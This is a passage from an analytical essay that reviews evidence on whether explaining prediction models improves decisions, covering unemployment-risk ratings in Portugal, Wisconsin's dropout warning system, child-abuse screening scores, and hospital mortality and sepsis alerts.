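The lists came from SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each variable moved a prediction away from the average one. If "over 56" is on a jobseeker's list, her age raised the model's output. Wan and colleagues argue that a counsellor will easily take it to mean that she will stay unemployed because she is over 56, since the list has the form of a causal statement. Counsellors already have a few such causes in mind, and seeing them on the list seems to confirm what they believed and makes them more confident in the rating.

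The list isn't even a stable description of the model, because SHAP divides credit between overlapping variables. Suppose receiving a certain benefit adds 10 points to a person's predicted risk and a lack of qualifications adds 7. If the records contain a second variable that means almost the same as the benefit, each might get 5 points. Lack of qualifications would then top the list, although the prediction had not changed.

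### Estimating what counsellors believed

Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their decisions. They first predicted the final ratings from the jobseekers' characteristics, using a regression with a penalty that removes weak predictors. They raised the penalty until seven characteristics remained, including age, earlier long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They then used the same method to predict whether counsellors raised, kept or lowered the model's rating. Six characteristics, including citizenship of a country outside the EU, predicted that counsellors would raise it, and seven, including a college education, predicted that they would lower it.

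Overlap is the number of variables on a jobseeker's list that are also among the inferred beliefs. The researchers could calculate it in all six centres, because they knew what the list would have been where counsellors did not see one. The effect they estimated is a difference between two differences:

(confidence with large overlap − confidence with small overlap) where counsellors saw explanations, minus the same difference where they did not.

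The averages below follow from the published regression for the first set of beliefs.

| Overlap | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more variables | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The effect was 0.28 points (p < 0.01). It shrank to 0.08 when the low-overlap group included lists with one matching variable, and to 0.03 when the group included lists with two. For the second set of beliefs, the researchers compared lists with at least two matches to lists with none. The effect was 0.27 points when counsellors raised the rating (p < 0.01) and 0.10 when they lowered it (p < 0.05).

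In the table, familiar reasons hardly reassured counsellors. Explanations raised confidence by only 0.03 points when overlap was large but lowered it by 0.25 when there was none, so most of the effect came from unfamiliar reasons making counsellors less sure. The results fit the idea of confirmation better for ratings that counsellors raised, where explanations increased confidence by 0.18 points with overlap and reduced it by 0.09 without.

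The inferred beliefs are also doubtful. Counsellors chose their final ratings after seeing the model's, so the first list partly describes the model, as the researchers acknowledge. When the researchers later summarised the model's own predictions with nine variables, these included five of the seven supposed beliefs. The second method avoids this problem, but counsellors' corrections can be misinterpreted. Earlier long-term unemployment was associated with higher final ratings, but also with counsellors lowering the model's rating. They may well have agreed that it increases risk but thought that the model overestimated the increase.

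### Two jobseekers with the same score

Suppose the model gives Ana and Rui the same 70% risk, and their counsellor has one place on a retraining course. Ana's list of reasons includes four that the counsellor considers causes of long unemployment. The first is her age, because the counsellor has seen employers turn down older applicants. Rui's list begins with the fact that he left his last job by mutual agreement, which may only correlate with long unemployment. Perhaps firms in shrinking industries often part with staff this way, and the state of his industry will keep him out of work. His other reasons don't match the counsellor's beliefs about causes either.

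If the counsellor reacted like the average in the table, she would be slightly more confident about Rui's rating without explanations (3.88 against 3.73) and slightly more confident about Ana's with them (3.77 against 3.63). If she gave the place to whoever's rating she trusted more, the explanations would move it from Rui to Ana, even though their predicted risks are equal. Wan and colleagues warn of this kind of unfair allocation.

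The counsellor's extra confidence in Ana's rating could be reasonable if she is right about the causes. Employers' reluctance to hire older people will probably last, while the link between mutual agreement and long unemployment might disappear once other kinds of firm start using such agreements. She would be using causal knowledge to guess which prediction is more robust. But she can't tell from either list who would gain more from the course. The experiment also measured confidence, not who received help, and a shift of 0.28 points on a five-point scale may seldom change who receives it.

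### Whether the ratings became less accurate

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, used later employment outcomes to test whether explanations led to worse ratings. They collected these outcomes in December 2021, at least 17 months after the last registrations. They counted a final rating of "high" as correct if the person had been unemployed for a year or more, and treated "low" and "medium" ratings as predictions that the person would not be unemployed that long.

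The researchers looked for a belief among counsellors that conflicted with the model and found one about education. In the centres without explanations, the model tended to rate people with a college education as higher risk, other things being equal, while counsellors tended to lower those people's risk ratings. The analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When college was not among the six reasons, final ratings were 3.5 percentage points less accurate in centres with explanations (p < 0.05). When college was among them, the ratings were 13.9 points less accurate, an additional loss of 10.4 points (p < 0.001).

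The next table, calculated from the published coefficients, breaks this down by what the counsellor did. Each cell shows the difference in accuracy from the first cell, in points, for cases with the same risk score in the same quarter.

| Counsellor's decision | College among the reasons | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating | No | 0 | −2.4 |
| Kept the high rating | Yes | −0.9 | −8.2 |
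| Lowered it | No | −43.3 | −41.0 |
| Lowered it | Yes | −16.5 | −35.7 |

Counsellors were right much less often when they lowered a rating than when they kept it. But without explanations, they were 27 points more accurate when lowering ratings that partly reflected a college education than when lowering others. With explanations, this advantage fell to 5 points. Counsellors seem to have known something useful about some of the college-educated jobseekers. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, similarly found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information about their clients.

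Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew attention to the disputed feature and away from everything else. A counsellor who saw "college" in the list might have lowered the rating because of the degree, instead of considering the person's field and work record as she would have without the list. The table fits this account but can't confirm it, because explanations may also have changed which ratings counsellors chose to lower.

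The results on confidence are harder to reconcile. When counsellors lowered a high rating, explanations that mentioned college reduced their confidence by 0.16 points compared with explanations that did not. In the 2022 analysis, explanations led to a relative increase in confidence in lowered ratings when they listed features associated with lowering, such as college. The two analyses cover different sets of ratings, but the simple rule that familiar causes make counsellors more confident does not explain both results.

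An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations had a small positive effect on confidence and a negligible one on the quality of decisions. This is compatible with the 13.9-point loss, which would lower overall accuracy by less than half a point if it affected one rating in 30. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that explanations harm decisions when a listed reason contradicts what counsellors believe, but none that they improve decisions or make them worse in general.

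Accuracy is also an awkward measure here, because effective help can make a correct rating look wrong. If a counsellor rates 100 people as high risk, all of whom would otherwise stay unemployed, and training gets 20 of them into work, her ratings are scored as 80% accurate even though all 100 were correct. If explanations helped counsellors choose better support, that alone could have lowered the measured accuracy of high-risk ratings. The researchers did not report whether jobseekers in the centres with explanations found work sooner.

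### What six centres can establish

For technical reasons, the researchers could not randomise by counsellor, so they randomised six centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled whole centres could never give a p-value below 0.05, however large the effect. Wan and colleagues instead reshuffled individual observations, which treats jobseekers as if they had been assigned separately.

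This matters even if the centres were very similar. If only 1% of the variation in accuracy lay between centres, with about 955 high ratings per centre, the standard correction would multiply the variance of the estimate by 1 + 954 × 0.01, or about 10.5, and its standard error by about 3.2. The standard error of the 3.5-point loss would then rise from 1.5 points to almost 5, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

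The findings on overlap and college are somewhat more reliable, because they compare cases within the same centres. If counsellors at one centre are more confident about everyone, that difference cancels out. Wan and colleagues add that the effect on confidence grew with the difference in overlap, which they consider hard to explain by differences between centres. But if graduates find work more easily around one centre than another, counsellors who lower graduates' ratings will be right more often there, with or without explanations. With three centres in each group, the groups could differ in this way by chance.

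A Swiss experiment avoided this weakness. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers who saw a model's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients, 3,183 people in all. The service wanted caseworkers to give more support to people at risk of long unemployment, but they put more effort into people with short predicted unemployment. Those people became more likely to get a second meeting within a month and left unemployment sooner. Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers feared blame if someone with a good prediction failed to find a job. The caseworkers saw no explanations, so the experiment does not show whether explanations help. But it does show that staff can use a risk prediction to help the wrong people, which a more robust model or a better explanation would not necessarily prevent.

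The Portuguese experiment also overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Final ratings in the 5,728 high-risk cases were about eight points more accurate for people who registered in the first half of 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019. This may be because the pandemic kept more people out of work, which would have made more high ratings correct and more low and medium ratings wrong. Daum reports that IEFP managers had doubted that the service's previous model, which was about 70% accurate, could cope with an economic crisis. A change in the labour market may thus have affected accuracy more than explanations did in most high-risk cases.

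### What staff said about the tool

Interviews about the IEFP's earlier model suggest that many counsellors distrusted it. Carlos Santana, a statistician at the IEFP and former counsellor, told Daum that counsellors resisted technical tools and did not want to lose their power to deal directly with jobseekers. Managers attributed the scepticism to poor communication and a lack of training. These views come mostly from people at headquarters and predate the experiment. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, studied the counsellors themselves and described both detachment from decisions and attachment to them when an algorithm assesses the risk.

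The service did not tell counsellors which ratings had proved correct, so they had little basis for deciding when to trust the model or themselves. Wan and colleagues recommend showing counsellors where they and the model had each been wrong, and explaining why the model associates a college education with higher risk. A service could show these errors even with an unexplained model, because doing so requires only the ratings and the later outcomes.

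## Finding pupils at risk of dropping out

Schools, like employment offices, use predictions to decide who gets limited help. If a school has a fixed number of tutoring or mentoring places, a more accurate model may bring little benefit, so the school may be able to choose a model its staff can understand without losing much.

### Accuracy at the top of the list

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the two claims behind the supposed trade-off, that opaque models predict better and that people understand readable models better. They trained models on the records of 1,044 Portuguese pupils to predict who would fail the final year of secondary school. They also used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that the school could tutor a quarter of its pupils and that tax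 assessors could inspect a quarter of the houses.

Besides overall accuracy, they therefore measured precision in the top quarter. For pupils, this is the share of the 25% with the highest predicted risk who failed.

| Model | Readable | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: precision in top 25% | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | No | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
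| Random forest | No | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

On the pupil data, the best readable model matched the best opaque one, as the additive model did on the pneumonia records. The choice among readable models mattered more than the choice between readable and opaque ones. The decision tree was six percentage points less accurate overall than logistic regression, but 19 points less precise among the pupils ranked at highest risk. A school with 1,000 pupils and 250 places for early intervention would give about 193 places to pupils who were going to fail if it used logistic regression, and about 145 if it used the decision tree.

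On the housing data, the best opaque model beat the readable models by at most three points in accuracy but by at least seven in precision. An agency that compared only accuracy would have missed most of the opaque model's advantage.

The pupil figures probably overstate how well a real warning system would perform, because the counts of absences and past failures included data from the final year, which a school would not have in advance. Bell and colleagues argue that this extra information helped readable and opaque models alike, so the comparison between them should still hold.

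### Which models people could follow

To study the other half of the trade-off, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 Americans who worked in schools and 168 in property rental and leasing. Each person saw one opaque and one readable model from their own field. The opaque model was a random forest, shown with or without a SHAP diagram of what influenced the prediction. The readable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram.

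Participants predicted the model's output for a given pupil or house, and named the feature that most influenced its output overall. On average, they did no better at either task with readable models than with opaque ones. They also rated the readable models as more confusing. With the decision tree, many chose the feature at the root or at the end of a branch as the most important, contrary to the instructions. School staff were best at predicting the output of the random forest without a SHAP diagram.

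Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overloaded people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected the same in the flat-pricing experiments. Participants who said they were confused did worse at predicting outputs, though they may have felt confused because they found the task hard.

The result does not fully support the claim that opaque models can be both the most accurate and the most explainable. Every participant saw a ranking of the model's most important features, so nobody worked with a prediction alone. With about 160 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Participants also did not see the boosted trees, which were clearly the most precise model on the housing data.

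Nobody in the study chose which pupils to tutor, either. A teacher who can predict a model's output may still not know when to overrule it, as the flat-pricing experiments showed. The study is therefore better evidence that readable models are not always easy to use than it is of how they affect decisions.

### Wisconsin's warning system

The American state of Wisconsin has unusually good records for studying whether predictions help pupils. Its education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income, race and school size, to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools receive a list of pupils twice a year with green, yellow or red beside each name.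 School counsellors use the predictions mainly to decide which new high-school pupils to look at first.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system's predictions for about 215,000 pupils in their last year of middle school. The 2025 conference version has the same main conclusions. The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.86 its developer had estimated beforehand. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk.

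The ranking was less fair than these averages suggest. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80%, the system predicted a chance of graduating of about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for non-White pupils. A school that helped pupils in ranked order would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off, to estimate whether the labels helped. The system labels a pupil high-risk if her predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, is below 0.785. Pupils with totals of 0.784 and 0.786 are practically alike, but only the first gets the label. If pupils just below the cut-off graduate more often than the trend on the other side predicts, the likely cause is the label or the help it triggers.

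| Change in label | Pupils near the cut-off | Change in graduation rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of almost five points would be large, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are compatible with no effect. Perdomo and colleagues would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. The estimate is also weak evidence about any effect on pupils at the highest risk, who are far from the cut-off.

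Randomised trials of other warning systems have found small effects at most. In 2014, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt one. According to Perdomo and colleagues, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grades did not change. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the trial also reduced course failure. Liu and colleagues report a more encouraging result from Georgia State University, where a six-year trial of data-driven advising raised graduation by seven points. That programme gave students advice as well as predicting their risk, so the gain does not show what the predictions contributed.

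### Why a better ranking may do no more good

Suppose 1,000 pupils each have a 70% chance of graduating, and a mentor raises that chance by five points. The school has 100 mentors. One model picks 100 of these pupils, and another picks 100 different ones. The models disagree about every place, yet either list produces five extra graduates. In general,

extra graduates = number of places × average gain per pupil chosen.

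A more accurate model helps only if it raises the average gain. If a poor model assigns 20 of the places to pupils who are certain to graduate anyway, the school gets four extra graduates instead of five. But no ranking can produce more than five, whereas doubling the number of mentors or the effect of mentoring would produce ten. Hospital alerts likewise can't save more patients than the treatment they prompt.

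Perdomo and colleagues showed that Wisconsin may be close to this situation. They trained one model on all the available features and another only on features of the school and district, such as spending per pupil and average test scores. From about 40,000 test pupils, they selected the 11% each model rated most at risk, the same share that the state's system labels high-risk. Of the pupils selected using the first model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using the second.

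By the usual standard, the model with individual features is clearly better at finding future dropouts. But Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for a programme that raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for anyone who isn't almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils per year group, so helping 11% of them (7,150 pupils) would yield about 358 extra graduates, whichever model picked them.

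The argument depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. If help instead enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, accuracy matters again. The more accurate list then yields about 349 extra graduates and the school-based list 286, but the difference of 63 pupils is only 0.1% of the year group. The school-based list could also do better, because its pupils have better attendance and test scores and so may need less help to graduate. The records can't show which assumption is right, and Perdomo and colleagues did not try school-based targeting in practice.

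Staff can understand and defend a school-based rule without interpreting a pupil's individual probability of dropping out. The rule can also direct money to improvements that benefit whole schools, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable". But the rule would give a struggling pupil in a successful district low priority. About 10% of the test pupils fell outside the school-based high-risk group even though the fuller model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

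The rule may not be robust in other states. It works in Wisconsin because poor and affluent pupils mostly attend schools in different districts, and five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their findings to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City. Within Wisconsin, however, the case for accepting a less accurate model that people can understand is stronger than in the diagnostic experiments. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, but a pupil who gets help in place of another may benefit from it just as much.

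### What an explanation could add

If the limit is how well the help works, an explanation could be most useful by improving that help. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to turn a high-risk label into effective help. A list of the reasons for the label might supply some of that guidance.

Suppose half of 100 pupils need tutoring and half need help with attendance. The right kind of help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by eight percentage points, and the wrong kind raises it by two. A counsellor who guesses at random produces five extra graduates. If an explanation leads her to the right kind for 80% of pupils, she produces 6.8, more than any better ranking could achieve in the earlier example. All these numbers are invented, and the gain requires the explanation to identify a cause that the school can act on. Low family income may be a good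 predictor without helping a counsellor decide what to do. She may also already know about a pupil's absences, in which case an explanation that identifies them adds nothing.

Neither Bell and colleagues nor Perdomo and colleagues tested whether explanations lead staff to choose better help, and the Portuguese employment experiment didn't either. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot study at another employment service, where Behncke and colleagues gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that directly recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so information about what to do is not enough if staff don't accept it.

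### Screening reports of child abuse

Child protection staff, by contrast, can check more of what a model uses. American agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot investigate them all. Some show their staff a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Staff also have the caller's account and the family's records.

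For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado to find out what they wanted besides the model's score. The staff were sure they wanted to know why the model had made a prediction. One team wished it knew "how we got to the score". The researchers designed several displays, and 13 of the staff then used four of them to judge seven cases each, though not everyone finished. In 91.8% of the 73 case analyses, they found it helpful to see a list of the factors that raised or lowered the child's score. They found a display for testing "what if" questions helpful in 16.4%, and a general ranking of the model's factors helpful in none.

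The model was a regression, which researchers usually consider readable, but its factors still puzzled people. For one child, missing birth dates for two parents lowered the predicted risk, and a screener objected that missing dates could hardly protect a child. People had similar doubts about missing blood tests in the pneumonia model. Yet Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners used explanations to correct the model's errors. When screeners thought a score was wrong, they tended to disregard it altogether. They also worried that colleagues might mistake the "what if" display for a guide to causes.

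Zytek and colleagues measured how useful the displays seemed, not whether they improved decisions. The case data were partly synthetic, so there were no real outcomes to judge decisions against. The factor list's effect on decisions still needs to be tested, and the 91.8% is a reason to do so.

Staff elsewhere resisted wrong scores without being given any explanation of them. After Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score in August 2016, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the model, often recording a family's history as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones call workers had seen.

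Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations supported these choices. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. Workers were less consistent when scores were too high. The county required a supervisor's approval to dismiss cases flagged as highest-risk, and workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, including 57% of those flagged by mistake.

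Part of this success did not depend on detecting errors, because a worker who ignored the score and relied on the family's records would also investigate more of the families whose correct score was high. But the workers did not ignore the score altogether, because the share of flag-qualifying cases they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the success to the workers' access to the original records and their experience of screening without a score. They think an explanation might have exposed the fault by displaying the wrong inputs, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records.

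The fault was also easier to catch than most bad forecasts. A worker can see that a family has a long history when the score implies none, but a counsellor has no way of knowing that a pupil who looks likely to drop out will in fact graduate. Users' ability to catch an error therefore depends on the type of error as well as whether the decision concerns the present or the future.

The best evidence that a prediction can improve early intervention also comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall and did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Grimon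 and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had recently changed and whether an investigation would help.

In Grimon and Mills's trial, people used an accurate prediction as one piece of information and judged the benefit themselves. A school counsellor would have to do something similar with a risk score. The trial compared decisions made with and without access to the score, so it does not show whether a list of factors like Sibyl's would have prevented more injuries or fewer.

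## Warning hospital staff that a patient may deteriorate

Hospitals use prediction models to find inpatients who may soon die, develop sepsis or need intensive care, while staff still have time to help. A doctor who receives a warning can examine the patient, whereas a school may wait years to learn whether a warning about a pupil was right. The best evidence that such a model can save lives comes from a trial in Taiwan in which the alerts gave no reasons.

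### An alert that gave no reasons

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a deep-learning model that uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients will die. The researchers randomly assigned 15,965 adults on wards or in emergency departments, under the care of 39 doctors, to the alert system or to routine care.

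The model sent an alert when a patient's score was higher than 95% of the scores in an earlier population. Hospital patients were sicker than that population, so about 9% of them crossed the threshold. Their doctors received a text message within minutes. According to *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, the message identified the patient, warned of a high risk of death and asked the doctor to "intensively attend to patient's conditions". It also linked to the ECG and the model's prediction.

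The table shows the results. The death rates among high-risk patients come from *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a newsletter article. A hazard ratio of 0.83 means the rate of death was 17% lower with alerts.

| Outcome | With alerts | Routine care | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Death within 90 days, high-risk patients | 16% | 23% | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
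| Cardiac death, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

The overall result is only just significant, but the benefit appeared among the flagged patients, as it should have if the alerts worked. Their death rate was seven percentage points lower, or roughly one life saved for every 14 patients flagged. Because they made up 9% of all patients, this lowers the overall death rate by about 0.6 points, which is most of the observed difference.

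The large fall in cardiac deaths deserves more caution, because each group had about 700 high-risk patients and 0.2% of them is only one or two deaths. The fall also accounts for less than a third of the lives saved, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the alerts reduced mortality.

High-risk patients received more intensive care when their doctors got alerts. In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), Chin Lin, who led the study, said the team had not known what doctors should do after an alert, so it asked them to take alerts seriously and choose the care themselves. Lin said patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors would have given the visibly ill intensive care anyway.

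Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the study, told Merschel that the benefit might have come from closer attention and more testing rather than from the predictions. But the predictions determined which patients got that attention. If extra attention cuts any patient's risk of death by the same 31%, giving it to 100 of the patients the model flagged would save seven lives, compared with one or two among 100 randomly chosen patients, of whom about four would otherwise die.

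The control group had no alerts of any kind, so the trial can't show whether a simpler, readable score would have done as well. The trial also tested the researchers' own model in Taiwan, which provides little evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere. Several of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use it. Even so, trials with such an important outcome are rare. Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomized trials of medical AI he had just reviewed was designed mainly to reduce deaths.

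### From score to outcome

A warning helps a patient only if several things happen in turn. The model has to give her a high enough score to trigger an alert. Someone has to pay attention to the alert and do something that she would not otherwise have done, and the patient has to benefit from it. As a formula,

patients saved = F · a · c · b,

where F is the number of endangered patients the model flags, a is the share of them whose alerts receive attention, c is the share of those whose care then changes, and b is the share of those whom the change saves.

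*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of another ECG model, in which c was close to zero. The model checked inpatients' ECGs for signs that the heart was pumping weakly, which doctors can confirm with an ultrasound scan. Doctors ordered the scan for 17.1% of patients in the group with the model and 17.3% in the group without it. The death rates were 4.3% and 4.5%, which did not differ significantly.

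Robustness determines F. It also affects a, because staff who receive many false alarms may stop responding. An explanation can raise a and c by making an alert more convincing, and b by pointing to the right treatment. But it can't raise F, because when the model fails to flag an endangered patient, there is no alert to explain.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 inpatients will deteriorate, and a model flags 80% of those 20. Its specificity, the share of the other patients it does not flag, is 95% at the hospital that developed it and 85% at a new one.

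| Specificity | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 85% | 16 | 147 | 10% |

False alarms triple because the lower specificity applies to the 980 patients who are in no danger. Suppose that staff attend to 75% of the alerts when there are 65, change the care of half the endangered patients they attend to, and save a quarter of the patients whose care they change. They save 16 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.5 patients. If they attend to only half of the 163 alerts at the new hospital, they save one. To make up the loss, an explanation would have to lead them to change care for 75% of the endangered patients they attend to instead of 50%.

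Explanations could also save time. If staff need five minutes to check an alert without an explanation, checking the more specific model's alerts takes 325 minutes. If explanations cut each check to two minutes, checking the less specific model's alerts takes 326 minutes. This is probably the best argument for explaining warnings, since staff time is limited, but the explanations must let staff dismiss false alarms quickly without also dismissing correct alerts.

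### A sepsis model that failed outside its developer's tests

In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, in 7% of which the patient developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. It would have triggered alerts in 18% of hospitalizations while missing 67% of the sepsis cases.

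About 12% of the alerts were correct, and clinicians would have learned little from most of those. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

Some of the gap between these results and Epic's own came from how sepsis was defined rather than from a loss of robustness. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Differences between hospitals are clearer evidence that the model lacks robustness. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

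One likely cause was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could use the order as a shortcut, like the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

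If an explanation had listed a recent antibiotic order as the main reason for an alert, a doctor might have seen that the alert added nothing to what she already knew and dismissed it faster. She would still have had no warning about the patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed.

Epic's original sepsis model was a logistic regression, which people can often read. Its replacement, released in 2022, combines many decision trees. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But Epic had also addressed faults in the old model's design, and each health system had tuned the new one on its own patients, so the comparison does not show that opaque models are more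 robust.

Even after this tuning, the new model's false alarms varied widely. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Share of alerts that are correct | False alarms per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 163 |
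| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 112 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 58 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 39 |

Michigan would have had four times as many false alarms per 1,000 visits as MetroHealth. The score needed for 60% sensitivity also ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could receive far more alerts than it expected or miss far more patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, and that it performs worse on the complex cases at specialist centres.

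The table also leaves out patients for whom the model had no usable prediction before sepsis began. In the first hour, the model is reliable only with a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before that result was available.

### Fast responses and fewer deaths

TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that it produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

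TREWS displayed patient data that supported each alert, which may have encouraged staff to respond, but comparing the two systems can't isolate this effect because they also differ in other ways. TREWS's alerts were correct more often, and it waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending one. Its developers had also worked closely with nurses and doctors, which the 2026 commentary considers a major reason for its success.

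The TREWS researchers also studied deaths. According to Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, their study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. The commentary describes this as a trial that showed reduced mortality, but nobody randomly assigned patients to fast or slow responses.

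Clinicians may respond faster to patients who are already less likely to die. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the typical cases but only 40% of the confusing ones, and confirming a case quickly does not affect survival.

| Response | Typical cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
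|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Slow | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

Fast responses appear to lower mortality by more than four percentage points, even though they prevent no deaths. Statistical adjustment can correct this bias only to the extent that the hospital's records capture what made a case confusing. The bias could also make fast responses look worse than they are, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

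Even if fast responses did save lives, this would not establish that the supporting data helped, because the alerts displayed the same kind of supporting data whether staff responded quickly or slowly. Researchers would also have to show that staff respond faster with the data than without it.

### Better forecasts, same decisions

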